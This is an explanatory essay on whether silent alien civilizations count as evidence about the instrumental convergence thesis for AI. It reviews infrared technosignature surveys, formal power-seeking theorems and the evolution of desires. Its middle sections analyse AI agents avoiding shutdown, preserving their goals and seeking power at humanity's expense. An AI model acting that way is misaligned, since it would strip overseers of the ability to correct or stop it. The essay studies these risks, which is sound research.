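# Are evolved alien civilizations a valid sample for testing claims about what artificial agents will want?

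## What is the argument from alien civilizations to artificial agents?

The galaxy has more than a hundred billion stars, many of them older than the Sun, yet nobody has found a sign of any civilization except humanity's. This puzzle, called the Fermi paradox, usually comes up in discussions of how common life is, but it also comes up in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Some theorists hold that almost any capable agent will gather resources and spread, whatever its goals. If that is true of agents in general, it should be true of aliens too, and astronomers should be able to detect aliens that have been spreading for long enough. Some people take the lack of any such detection as evidence that the theorists are wrong, and that advanced AI systems may be less inclined to gather resources than the theory predicts.

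In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Capable agents with very different goals converge on expansion, meaning the continuing acquisition of matter, energy and territory beyond the home planet.
2. Old civilizations would have had time for visible expansion, meaning expansion that changes stars or galaxies enough for present telescopes to notice.
3. Astronomers have seen no visible expansion.
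4. So either there are no such civilizations, or the convergence in step 1 fails.
5. Whatever holds of those civilizations holds of AI as well.

Step 2 depends on how long it takes to cross the galaxy compared with the galaxy's age. A probe moving at 1% of the speed of light would cross the galaxy, roughly 100,000 light-years wide, in about ten million years. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so a civilization with even a modest head start could have crossed it long ago. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) cites arguments based on this timescale by Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980.

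Step 4 leaves out the possibilities that civilizations might expand in ways telescopes miss, or might be too young or too far away to detect. Only one of its two branches bears on AI, because if no other civilizations exist, the empty sky is not evidence about what capable agents want. The first four steps concern evolved beings or whatever those beings built, while step 5 applies the result to machines that people design and train. Whether evolved aliens are a valid sample for claims about AI depends on whether step 5 is sound.

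### The instrumental convergence thesis

The literature on Step 1 starts by distinguishing final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with a final goal. Suppose one machine has the final goal of proving a hard theorem and another has the final goal of keeping a city's trains on time. These goals are unrelated, but both machines would do better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and neither can achieve its goal if someone switches it off. Each therefore has a reason to acquire resources and stay switched on, even though nobody gave it those goals.

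Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that this pattern would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. Such systems would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, acquire resources, and express their goals as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the system prefers it. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. That qualification matters for any test by telescope, because a civilization that had deliberately curbed its own appetite for resources would not be evidence against his claim. Omohundro's drives are instrumental goals, but the term is easy to confuse with built-in drives such as hunger, which selection or training puts into an agent directly and which the agent follows without deriving them from anything else.

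The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its general form in 2012, now called the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals would probably pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as survival and resources, because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Omohundro had written about AI systems, but Bostrom's thesis covers intelligent agents in general, so it extends to intelligent aliens.

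The argument needs one more assumption to get from an agent wanting resources to it wanting the galaxy. If an agent wants as much of something as possible, another star is always of some use to it. If it wants a fixed amount, the case is weaker, although defenders of the thesis reply that the agent could never be quite certain it had reached its target and would want spare resources as insurance. Later formal versions of the thesis state these conditions precisely.

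### Where the two kinds of agent get their motives

Step 5 connects evolved agents and artificial agents. An evolved agent is one whose motives natural selection shaped, perhaps with later influence from culture. An artificial agent is one that other agents designed or trained, and most current AI systems are trained by gradient descent.

Natural selection is change in a population because heritable variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce. Small differences can make a rare variant common. If carriers of a variant leave 10% more surviving offspring than non-carriers, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, and a variant that begins in one individual out of a hundred makes up about 99% of the population after a hundred generations. A variant may affect an animal's body or what the animal wants. The process involves no foresight, and an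 animal that eats because it is hungry need not know that eating helps it leave descendants.

Gradient descent is the training method that repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that reduces its measured error. The network is a large mathematical function, and the parameters are the numbers in it that training can change. In the first stage of training a language model, for example, the network assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a passage, and the error is larger the less probability it gave to the word that did come next. Calculus then yields, for every parameter, the slope of the error: whether a small increase would raise or lower it, and how steeply. The training program moves each parameter a small step downhill,

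θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old),

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error, ∇L for its slopes and η for the size of the step. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Later stages often score whole answers in place of single words, and the parameters still move along a gradient. The network does not have to survive or leave offspring for any of this to work. The engineers choose the error, and the parameters follow it.

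### What astronomers have looked for

The searches behind step 3 mostly look for heat. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that a civilization that captures a large part of a star's light must eventually give off the energy as infrared radiation. Astronomers call the structures that capture the light a Dyson sphere, even if they are a swarm of separate satellites. An advantage of looking for heat is that astronomers don't have to guess whether aliens want to send messages.

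Early searches of single stars were small. Jason Wright's review *Dyson Spheres* (2020) describes one that covered 384 nearby Sun-like stars and found no good candidate. The second paper of *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo and colleagues, 2024) combined optical and infrared catalogues for about five million stars and found seven candidates, all of them small red stars that emit more mid-infrared light than such stars should.

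Later work has weakened the case for all seven candidates. WISE, the satellite that supplied the infrared data, took blurry images, and Andrew Blain warned in *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) that the sky contains many distant galaxies that are bright at the same wavelengths. According to *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), he estimated that one rare type of dusty galaxy is common enough to explain all seven by chance alignment. For *Project Hephaistos* (2026), the fourth paper in the series, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues then observed two of the seven with the James Webb Space Telescope. In both cases the extra infrared light came from a background galaxy about one arcsecond from the star, a separation far too small for WISE to resolve. The evidence for the other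 five is less direct, but radio emission near several of them suggests the same explanation. The search also extended only to 300 parsecs, or about 1,000 light-years, which is a small part of the galaxy.

Searches of whole galaxies cover much more space in much less detail. They look for Type III civilizations, which use energy on the scale of their entire galaxy. Curtis and colleagues review the earlier attempts. A 2015 survey examined about 100,000 infrared sources but could exclude only civilizations taking at least 50 to 80% of the starlight, because ordinary dusty galaxies can look very similar to engineered ones. A 2016 search covered roughly three million galaxies but could detect only those completely enclosed at temperatures just above that of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills space.

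Two surveys from 2026 improve on this in different ways. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, used a large sample of 19,617 nearby galaxies. For each galaxy, they calculated how much waste heat could be present if all the observed mid-infrared light were artificial. They then applied a standard rule for null results. If a fraction f of galaxies hosted a civilization of the relevant kind, the chance of finding none among N galaxies would be (1 − f)^N, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/N. They conclude that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies can host a civilization that turns 21% or more of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at about room temperature.

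The 0.016% figure is probably too strong. Huang and colleagues count towards N only galaxies whose measured infrared light is already below the threshold, but a real host would be above it and so be excluded. A limit of 0.016% corresponds to about 18,600 galaxies, which leaves roughly a thousand that the method cannot rule out as hosts. The survey had also already removed galaxies with the colours of a starburst or an active black hole, and Curtis and colleagues object that this could exclude a genuine host. It seems safer to say that about 95% of the remaining galaxies showed too little infrared light for engineering on this scale.

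Curtis and colleagues modelled 129 galaxies individually, fitting the light from each one's stars, gas, dust and central black hole across 24 wavelength bands. A swarm of collectors has to dim the starlight by as much as it adds in the infrared, and fitting the whole spectrum makes it possible to test whether the two amounts match. To test the method, they added artificial swarms of various sizes to the data in 1,419 trials. In galaxies that form few new stars, they could detect swarms that captured as little as 4 or 5% of the starlight. None of the 129 real galaxies fitted better with a swarm than without one. Because the sample is small, this sets only a modest limit on galaxies in general. At 95% confidence, fewer than 2.6% of them have swarms that capture a quarter of the starlight.

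Step 3 is therefore well supported for civilizations that remake their galaxies, but much weaker for those that do less. These surveys would all miss a civilization that used a thousandth of the light of a galaxy like the Milky Way, or about the output of thirty million Suns. Such a civilization might even occupy a great many dim stars unnoticed, since bright stars produce most of a galaxy's light. Dim stars last far longer, so they may also be the better long-term supply of energy.

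### A sample with no members

A statistical sample ordinarily consists of observed cases, but nobody has observed what an alien civilization does once it can expand. The argument instead relies on a prediction about beings nobody has seen and on one null result.

Let N be the number of civilizations old enough and near enough for telescopes to detect their activity, c the share of them that expand, and d the share of expansions that present surveys would notice. The expected number of detections is N × c × d. The surveys limit only this product, so they don't separately limit c, the only factor that has to do with motives. They would find nothing if there were no civilizations, if ten thousand existed and all stayed at home, or if ten thousand expanded in ways the surveys would miss.

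There is also a good case that N is the small number. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, an overview of a paper he wrote with Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, Anders Sandberg discusses the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations by multiplying factors such as the share of suitable planets on which life begins. Several of those factors are very uncertain. When the calculation includes that uncertainty instead of using a single best guess for each factor, it gives a large probability of little or no alien life, even with the optimistic estimates in the literature. On that account, the silence is not very surprising, and we can accept the first branch of step 4 without doubting the convergence thesis.

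Robert Freitas raised a different objection to the inference in his essay *Fermi's Paradox*. The usual argument is that if aliens existed, they should be here or be visible, and since they are not, they do not exist. Freitas objected that "should" is a subjective judgement and weaker than "must", so the absence of aliens here does not prove that they don't exist. He is right about proof, but when a prediction that seemed likely fails, the failure is still some evidence against the hypothesis behind it. How strong that evidence is depends heavily on what one believed about N beforehand.

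### An early dispute about machines in the sky

People worried about AI risk debated this online early on. They used "unfriendly AI" for a machine that pursues its own goals at its makers' expense and "friendly AI" for one that looks after its makers' interests. One participant reasoned that any alien intelligence we might meet would probably be a machine, and that an unfriendly machine would spread more easily than a friendly one because it has no duty to its makers or to living planets. Unfriendly machines should therefore be easier to see, which makes their absence stronger evidence than the absence of friendly ones. On this reasoning, either intelligence is extremely rare, or it arises elsewhere but has never turned into the galaxy-consuming optimizer that AI theorists fear.

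Most of the replies attacked the claim about visibility. A friendly AI would also have reasons to expand quickly, both to gather resources for its makers and to get ahead of any hostile rival. Sparing inhabited planets would hardly slow it down, because most of the matter in space is lifeless. If one kind of machine travels at 99.999% of the speed of light and the other very slightly faster, the night sky looks the same. On this view, the silence counts about equally against both kinds, and the person who started the discussion came to agree.

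Others doubted that the labels "friendly" and "unfriendly" made sense for aliens. A machine is friendly only relative to someone's values, so one that faithfully served one alien species might be lethal to every other. Without those labels, we can conclude from the sky at most that nothing nearby has both wanted limitless expansion and been capable of it, which isn't a conclusion about AI in particular.

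In the most useful comment, the commenter asked whether, if the convergence thesis is roughly right and nearly every powerful agent expands, the rare exceptions are mostly agents with naturally selected values. The commenter found this plausible, since evolved creatures might come to value restraint or respect for others' territory more often than chance would suggest, whereas a goal written into a machine at random would seldom include either. Whether selection does tend to produce restraint is a question for evolutionary theory. Another participant answered that this explains very little of the silence if both groups expand with very high probability, and the commenter accepted that. The suggestion still weakens step 5, because if the exceptions are mostly evolved, a galaxy could contain many civilizations that stayed at home, and artificial agents with other kinds of goals might still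 expand almost without exception.

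## Do convergence claims cover evolved and artificial agents alike?

What aliens do can count against a claim about AI only if the claim covers both. Bostrom worded the instrumental convergence thesis to cover every intelligent agent, but people use its name for at least three claims:

- The usefulness claim is that more resources would raise the chance of achieving most final goals in most situations.
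- The random-goals claim is that an agent whose goals come at random from some stated distribution will probably seek resources.
- The trained-AI claim is that AI systems trained by present methods will in fact seek resources.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the thesis in a similar way. He notes that Bostrom starts with the claim that certain things would help agents achieve their goals, then infers a further claim, that many agents will probably pursue those things. Thorstad then states a much stronger claim, that agents will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He thinks the argument that power-seeking AI would be catastrophic needs this strongest claim, and that the leading arguments for it fail.

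### What stay-at-home aliens would refute

Suppose astronomers found an old civilization that could have spread through its galaxy but had stayed on its home planet. The usefulness claim would apply to it, because it would have final goals, but its staying home would hardly count against the claim. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Likewise, a civilization might know what it could do with another thousand stars and still prefer to leave them as they are.

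Resources can also be useful without being worth the effort of getting them. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and he questions whether the existing accounts support dangerous convergence. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it raises the chance of achieving it. A civilization already 99.9999% certain of achieving its goal might still promote that goal by taking another star, but this could raise its chance of success by at most one in a million, which might not justify a voyage of several centuries.

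The trained-AI claim is different, because a civilization of evolved beings isn't an instance of it at all. Nothing such beings did could refute it directly. Their staying home could only make it less plausible by analogy, and whether the analogy is any good is what we are trying to find out. (If machines trained by similar methods ran the civilization, it would be a much better test.)

Even if evolved aliens are a good analogy for AI, the searches can only detect activity on a much larger scale than control of one planet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, so an AI system could control everything on the planet without producing enough heat for any of the searches to detect from another star. Thorstad's strongest claim could therefore be true of AI even if no agent ever remakes a galaxy.

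The random-goals claim seems the most likely of the three to cover both evolved and artificial agents, because it is stated without reference to an agent's origin. It is also the only one supported by theorems.

### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards, and an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes total discounted reward.

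They defined the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there on, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

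In one of their examples, an agent can shut down, enter a room on its left or enter a room on its right, and it can't undo its choice. Shutdown is a single state that lasts forever. The agent can settle in only one state in the left-hand room, but in either of two in the right-hand room. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average reward of the better of two states, because it can choose between them.

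The main theorems apply to any assignment of rewards to states, without assuming that rewards are random in this way. They compare actions across every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then, under some further conditions on the environment, the action with more options is the better choice under at least as many shufflings as the other action is. The proof pairs each shuffling that favours the smaller set of options with one that favours the larger set, obtained by swapping the rewards of matching states.

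For an agent that cares about its long-run average reward, this means that avoiding shutdown is optimal under at least half of the shufflings. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the figure for this example to at least three-quarters, because the agent can settle in four states, including shutdown, and shutdown is best only if it has the highest reward of the four. The share could be far larger in a richer environment. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for the character in the video game Pac-Man to die immediately.

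These results are about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that very patient agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Patience matters a great deal at interstellar scales. If each step of the model is a year and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward a thousand years away counts for less than a ten-thousandth of the same reward today. The theorems also assume that the agent always knows what state it is in and acts optimally. No civilization or AI system does both, but Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalize.

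Thorstad objects that the count depends on how one describes the options. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Anyone who replies that a sophisticated agent would see all those states as much the same has to accept that counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour.

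The objection also applies to alien futures. If "staying home" is counted as one outcome and each pattern of colonies as a separate one, nearly every goal will seem to favour expansion, but a single planet also has an enormous number of possible histories. A defender of the theorems could answer that a civilization that expands keeps its home planet and all those possible histories. That's true only if expansion uses up nothing the home planet needs and closes off none of its options.

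### Other results about random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and a bias towards preserving its present desires. To see how the first can arise, suppose an agent has three options. Two each lead to a definite outcome, and the third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. If the value of each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the coin toss is the best option in 7 cases out of 24, or about 29% of the time, compared with 33% if all three options were equally likely to be best. The coin toss is best less often because its value is the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be extreme than a single one.

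According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering humans might close options off, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with. None of the three tendencies clearly favours expansion into space. Colonies many light-years apart are hard to supervise, so founding them leaves much to chance. Their inhabitants might also come to want different things from the founders, so a civilization that wanted to preserve its values might have a reason to stay together.

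Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original idea. He considers agents that maximize expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An agent counts as random if its utility function is drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, excludes no region of possible utility functions, and gives zero probability to agents that are indifferent between all outcomes.

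Tarsney measures power by the set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If its set is larger in every direction, as it might be for an agent with more money or energy, a random agent chooses it with probability 1. When two positions lead to different outcomes, a random agent still tends to choose the more powerful one if, after we relabel the outcomes, the smaller set would fit inside the larger one with room to spare on every side.

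In most real choices, though, each option closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict how random agents tend to choose. His proof works for three or more outcomes. With ten, for example, one position might let the agent rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, while another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12 and leave the rest at 1/12 each.

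An agent that would be happy with any outcome except one prefers the first position, where it is certain to be happy, to the second, where its chance is 11 in 12. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second position, where its chance of getting it is 3 in 12, compared with 1 in 9 in the first. Both agents want power, but of different kinds, and the three conditions on the distribution don't determine which kind of agent is more common.

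An alien species could be like either of them. A species that dreaded a few disasters and found everything else acceptable might put its effort into security and take other stars only if that made it safer. One that wanted something rare and difficult might need every star it could reach. We can't say which it would be if we know only that it has goals.

Tarsney thinks convergence will be more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. It may predict relatively little in a crowded world, where even the strongest agents can't hope for such power and seeking power is very risky. A civilization and an AI system could differ in this respect even if their goals came from the same distribution. A civilization alone in its galaxy has no rivals for the other stars, while an AI system on Earth begins among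 people and other AI systems that can resist it.

### Why the distribution matters

We can predict an agent's behavior by counting shufflings only if each shuffling is about equally likely to be the agent's actual goal. In the example with two rooms, shutdown is best in at most a quarter of the shufflings. But a developer could train systems to accept shutdown and succeed with nine out of ten, and the theorem would still be true. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that this may be hard. Thorstad similarly argues that an agent acts on the values it has, so we can't directly infer what it will do from what it would do with shuffled values.

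Evolution also departs from an even spread of goals, but in a more predictable direction than training does. Creatures that preferred the equivalent of shutdown would have left few descendants, so living creatures should care about survival more often than a count of shufflings suggests. Training can push either way, depending on what the engineers reward and what the network learns from those rewards. Tarsney says that he has given no argument for treating the goals of real AI systems as random or nearly so. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones, which brings it closer to the claim about trained AI, but finding out what training actually produces takes experiments.

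Observing aliens could therefore show that a convergence theorem doesn't apply to them, but it couldn't refute the theorem, which has been proved. Suppose each of ten independent civilizations would have at least a 50% chance of expanding if its goals were random. The chance that none expands would then be at most 1 in 1,024, so if astronomers found ten such civilizations and none had expanded, one of the assumptions would almost certainly be wrong. Most likely, the civilizations' goals didn't come from an even distribution, or their situation didn't match the model. We would have learned something about how evolution distributes goals, but nothing yet about how training does.

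### The reference class problem

Even if we set aside the question of distributions and forecast whether AI will expand from how often agents of some kind do, we have to choose which agents to count. This group is called the reference class, and it is often unclear which one to use. For example, an insurer estimating the probability that a 60-year-old man will live to 80 could use the survival rate for men his age, smokers his age or keen cyclists his age. He belongs to all three groups, and their rates differ. A narrower group describes him better but contains fewer people, and the group of people exactly like him contains only him.

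The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this difficulty affects the other main accounts of probability as well as the one that defines it as frequency, except where they constrain probabilities so little that they give little guidance. If he is right, there may be no such thing as the probability that the man lives to 80, only his probability as a smoker, as a cyclist and so on.

The difficulty is worse with aliens, because AI belongs to some of the groups that include them but not to others. Suppose astronomers learned of a thousand civilizations that could have expanded and hadn't. Using the galaxy surveys' rule for null results, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the group expand, but the forecast for AI would depend on which group we took those civilizations to represent.

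| If we file the aliens under | Is an AI system a member? | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed agents | Yes, if it pursues goals | Expansion is very unlikely |
| Products of natural selection | No, if engineers trained it | None |
| Technological societies | Only as part of one | Humanity and its machines will probably stay home as a whole, whatever a single system wants |
| Minds not made by humans | No | None from the aliens; humans themselves may be the closest comparison, and they have settled every continent except Antarctica |

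All four descriptions are true of the aliens, so we need some other reason to prefer one.

A natural remedy is to choose the reference class by what causes the trait in question. An insurer who knows how smoking damages the lungs has a reason to group a man who smokes with other smokers rather than with people who share his surname. Tarsney supports this approach, concluding that predicting an agent's choices can require substantive information about the process that generated its utility function.

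There are two obvious explanations for why an agent would want resources. It may work out that resources would help with its goals, in which case the same claim covers aliens and AI, however they came about. Or the desire may have evolved directly, as hunger did. In that case, the aliens' behaviour is evidence about AI only if training produces a similar desire.

Choosing by mechanism is harder when the evidence is an empty sky, because a failure to expand could have many causes. If travel between stars takes more resources than it returns, even with the most advanced technology, that would hold back machines as well as living things, and the result would carry over to AI almost completely. If the aliens stayed home because evolved appetites are limited and theirs were satisfied, an artificial agent with an unlimited goal might behave quite differently. We would need to know why they stayed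 home, and we can't learn that from the empty sky alone.

It is also unclear how finely to describe a mechanism. Natural selection and gradient descent differ in detail, but both improve something through many small steps. Aliens and AI belong in the same class if repeated improvement is what matters, but not if reproduction is. Evidence could settle which one matters. If repeated improvement is enough to produce a drive for resources, trained systems that have never had to reproduce should often show one.

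### Predicting aliens from the thesis

In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane reasons in the other direction, starting from the convergence thesis and working out how aliens would behave. He argues that any intelligent agent, including artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's), will try to preserve itself and amass resources. Yet he predicts that we'll see no widespread colonization.

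Lane argues that an advanced civilization would have plentiful energy and could recycle materials or mine them near its own star more easily than it could bring them from another. The one resource worth fetching would be information, which is easy to send. Other civilizations would be the best source of it and also the greatest danger, since even a backward one might advance very quickly. Lane concludes that the safest policy is to hide, watch the neighbours through small self-copying probes, and destroy any neighbour that becomes a threat. An empire of a hundred planets would be a hundred times as easy to find as a single planet, and its colonies might become rivals.

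Such a civilization does expand modestly, though its expansion would not be visible to telescopes. Lane estimates that probes travelling at 1% of the speed of light could spread through the galaxy's disc in about five million years, building more probes from local materials as they went.

If convergent goals can lead either to a galaxy full of solar collectors or to complete silence, an empty sky can neither confirm nor refute the convergence thesis. At one point Lane comes close to arguing in a circle. He cites the apparent absence of Type III civilizations as support for his view that advanced societies don't need ever more energy, and that view then helps him predict that we'll see no widespread colonization. Taking the empty sky as a refutation of the thesis also relies on an assumption, that agents who want resources would go and get them in a way we could see.

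A fair test would need independent evidence about the assumptions in between. Engineers can estimate what it would cost to send a probe to another star, and physicists can study how well a civilization could hide its waste heat, without anyone finding an alien. Lane proposes ranking reports of unidentified objects by how strongly they suggest extraterrestrial visitors, then checking whether the highest-ranked reports also fit the behaviour he predicts, such as keeping away from cities. A positive result might be some evidence of cautious visitors, but it would be little evidence of convergence, because visitors might be cautious for many other reasons.

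The argument about transport costs also depends on what the aliens ultimately want. It works for a society whose members live in one place and need supplies brought to them, but not for an agent that can meet its goal anywhere. Bostrom's imaginary machine that wants as many paperclips as possible, for example, could make them wherever it found metal. Lane sets ultimate goals aside because he thinks we can know nothing about them. But if evolved beings tend to care about a home and a community and some machines don't, his reasons why aliens would stay home would apply mainly to evolved beings.

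### Similar reach, different values

Aliens and AI can belong to the same class for some purposes and to different classes for others. One AI-safety researcher treated them this way when comparing the futures that different minds might create. He guessed that a universe shaped by a randomly chosen alien species would probably be much better, by human standards, than one shaped by a misaligned AI (one that doesn't want what its makers would ideally want). Evolution puts different species under similar pressures, so he expected some overlap between their values and ours. He thought, for example, that creatures that depend on others outside their family, and can't calculate the exact benefit of every favour, might come to care about a wide circle of others. Training an AI to do well at chosen tasks needn't have that effect. He stressed that these were rough guesses, and that shared concerns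 could also make the worst alien futures worse.

He made no such distinction about capability. He expected both aliens and human-built AI to have reached the limits of technology by the time they met, and each to control a vast region of space. He also thought the nearest aliens were probably more than a hundred million light-years away, so he could accept that we see no sign of them without doubting that advanced agents expand.

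This division works only if an agent's final values make little difference to how far it spreads. That may be true of most values, since an agent that wants to fill the universe with art needs stars as much as one that wants to fill it with paperclips. But a species that cares about leaving other worlds alone would spread less. If evolved agents are more likely to show such restraint, as the commenter in the early online debate suggested, they will differ from artificial agents in how far they spread as well as in what they value.

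## Would natural selection make alien civilizations expansionist?

Whether evolved beings would lean towards expansion or restraint depends on how natural selection gives a creature its wants. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, sets out what biologists commit themselves to when they call a preference an adaptation. For the human taste for sugar, the commitments are roughly these:

1. Some ancestors liked sweet food more than others did, and the difference was heritable.
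2. Those who liked it more left more descendants on average, because the liking led them to ripe fruit and other rich sources of energy.
3. Over many generations, selection built a mechanism in the brain that makes sweet things pleasant.
4. The genes behind that mechanism became established in the population.

None of these steps gives anyone a desire to spread their genes. The preference also need not still be useful. Symons counts the taste for sugar as an adaptation whether or not it helps people today.

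In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) describe a common mistake. Because minds contain parts that seek goals, and evolution can look like a goal-seeking process, people conclude that organisms share evolution's "goal" and strive to maximize their descendants. Some biologists thought roughly this way. Robin Dunbar, whom Tooby and Cosmides quote, suggested that the variety of social strategies within a species comes from one underlying rule, such as maximizing the number of offspring one raises to maturity. Aliens who followed that rule would be committed expansionists, because every habitable planet would give them room for more descendants.

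Symons gives an example of behavior that people trying to maximize their offspring wouldn't show. The Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, had only recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. The anthropologist Robert Bailey had known Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day for enough tobacco or cannabis to last twelve hours. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, although wealthier Efe men were more likely to obtain wives. Their brains evolved before these drugs arrived, which might explain the behavior.

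### Why selection works through proxies

Economists have modelled why selection produces stand-ins, or proxies, such as hunger, when all that counts in evolution is descendants. In the model of Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. Either choice gives it some probability of success, meaning that it survives long enough to reproduce. The agent has only imperfect clues about those probabilities, from which it forms an estimate, δ, of how much accepting would improve its chances. Success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, and the act of accepting has a utility of its own, y. The agent accepts if

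y + δ > 0.

If δ were always accurate, the best value of y would be zero, and an agent that cared only about reproducing would do better than one that also enjoyed eating. But suppose δ is always 0.1 too low because the agent can't properly account for the risk of famine next year. Setting y to 0.1 then corrects the error exactly. Samuelson and Swinkels show that, except in special cases, some enjoyment or dislike of the act itself is useful whenever the agent processes its information imperfectly.

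Mutations can also adjust a desire much more easily than they can supply knowledge. A mutation can strengthen sexual desire, but it would take a vast number of them to encode the facts that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth and that this chance varies with age and health. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar at Simon Fraser University, explained our love of food by a similar division between our long evolutionary history, which has established that food is good for us, and the individual, who knows where the food is.

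In the model, an action needs its own utility only to the extent that the agent can't foresee where the action leads. For example, courtship doesn't have to be enjoyable if the agent enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it. Similarly, if an alien's ancestors could work out that more land meant more food, there would have been little selection for wanting land for its own sake. We should therefore expect the strongest built-in drives for territory in creatures that couldn't foresee its benefits.

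An experiment with simulated agents shows an instrumental goal turning into a built-in one. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) placed a learning agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness was the number of time steps it spent not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. They tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a reward to every combination of hunger and thirst, to see which produced the fittest agents over a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

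Every reward function that did better than the best one based on hunger alone also penalized thirst. Agents penalized too heavily for thirst drank often but ate less. An agent rewarded only for eating could in principle have learned to drink first, but it probably learned more slowly because the benefit of drinking arrived several steps later. Singh and colleagues found the best function by trying them all, so the experiment shows which wants would be useful to an evolving creature but not how quickly selection would produce them.

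The desires that evolve as proxies for reproductive success needn't all favour expansion. Hunger goes away after a meal. The desire for status is harder to satisfy because status depends on what others have, and a species that competed for it through possessions might never feel that it had enough. But status can also come from songs or scholarship, which don't require settling other star systems. Attachment to family and familiar places would keep many individuals at home. We can't infer how these desires would balance out just from knowing that a species evolved.

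### Birth control and fixed territories

Birth control is the clearest counterexample to the idea that evolved creatures want to multiply. It lets people satisfy their desire for sex, and often their desire to look after a child or two, while having far fewer children than they could. Women in many rich countries have fewer than two children on average, although those countries could feed many more people.

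This is weaker evidence about resources than about reproduction. A small family can use more energy than a large one, and a civilization could keep building after its population stopped growing. Birth control may also reduce births only temporarily. Tooby and Cosmides stress that selection acting now shapes future adaptations, not present ones. If people who want children for their own sake have more of them, and the difference is partly heritable, that desire should spread. With the 10% advantage from the earlier example, this would take about a hundred generations, or roughly 3,000 years for humans. A civilization a million years old might therefore have a much more direct urge to reproduce than we do, unless it had taken control of its own heredity.

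Many animals defend a territory without trying to enlarge it indefinitely. Doubling the radius of a round territory quadruples its area and doubles its border. If the original area already supplied all the food the animal could eat, the extra land brings only more patrolling and fights. Selection should favour an animal that stops expanding at about the point where the effort and risk of defending more land outweigh the benefit.

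Species still spread, because their young have to live somewhere. In 1977 William Hamilton and Robert May showed how strongly selection can favour leaving home. Their simplest model has a fixed number of sites, each with room for one adult, and every adult dies after producing many offspring. If a share p of the offspring that leave survive the journey, selection leads to a population in which the share that leaves is

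1/(2 − p).

Natural selection should favour just over half of offspring leaving home, even if 99 out of 100 that leave die on the way, because those that stay mostly compete with their own siblings for a single place. A species can therefore spread across a continent without any of its members wanting to occupy it.

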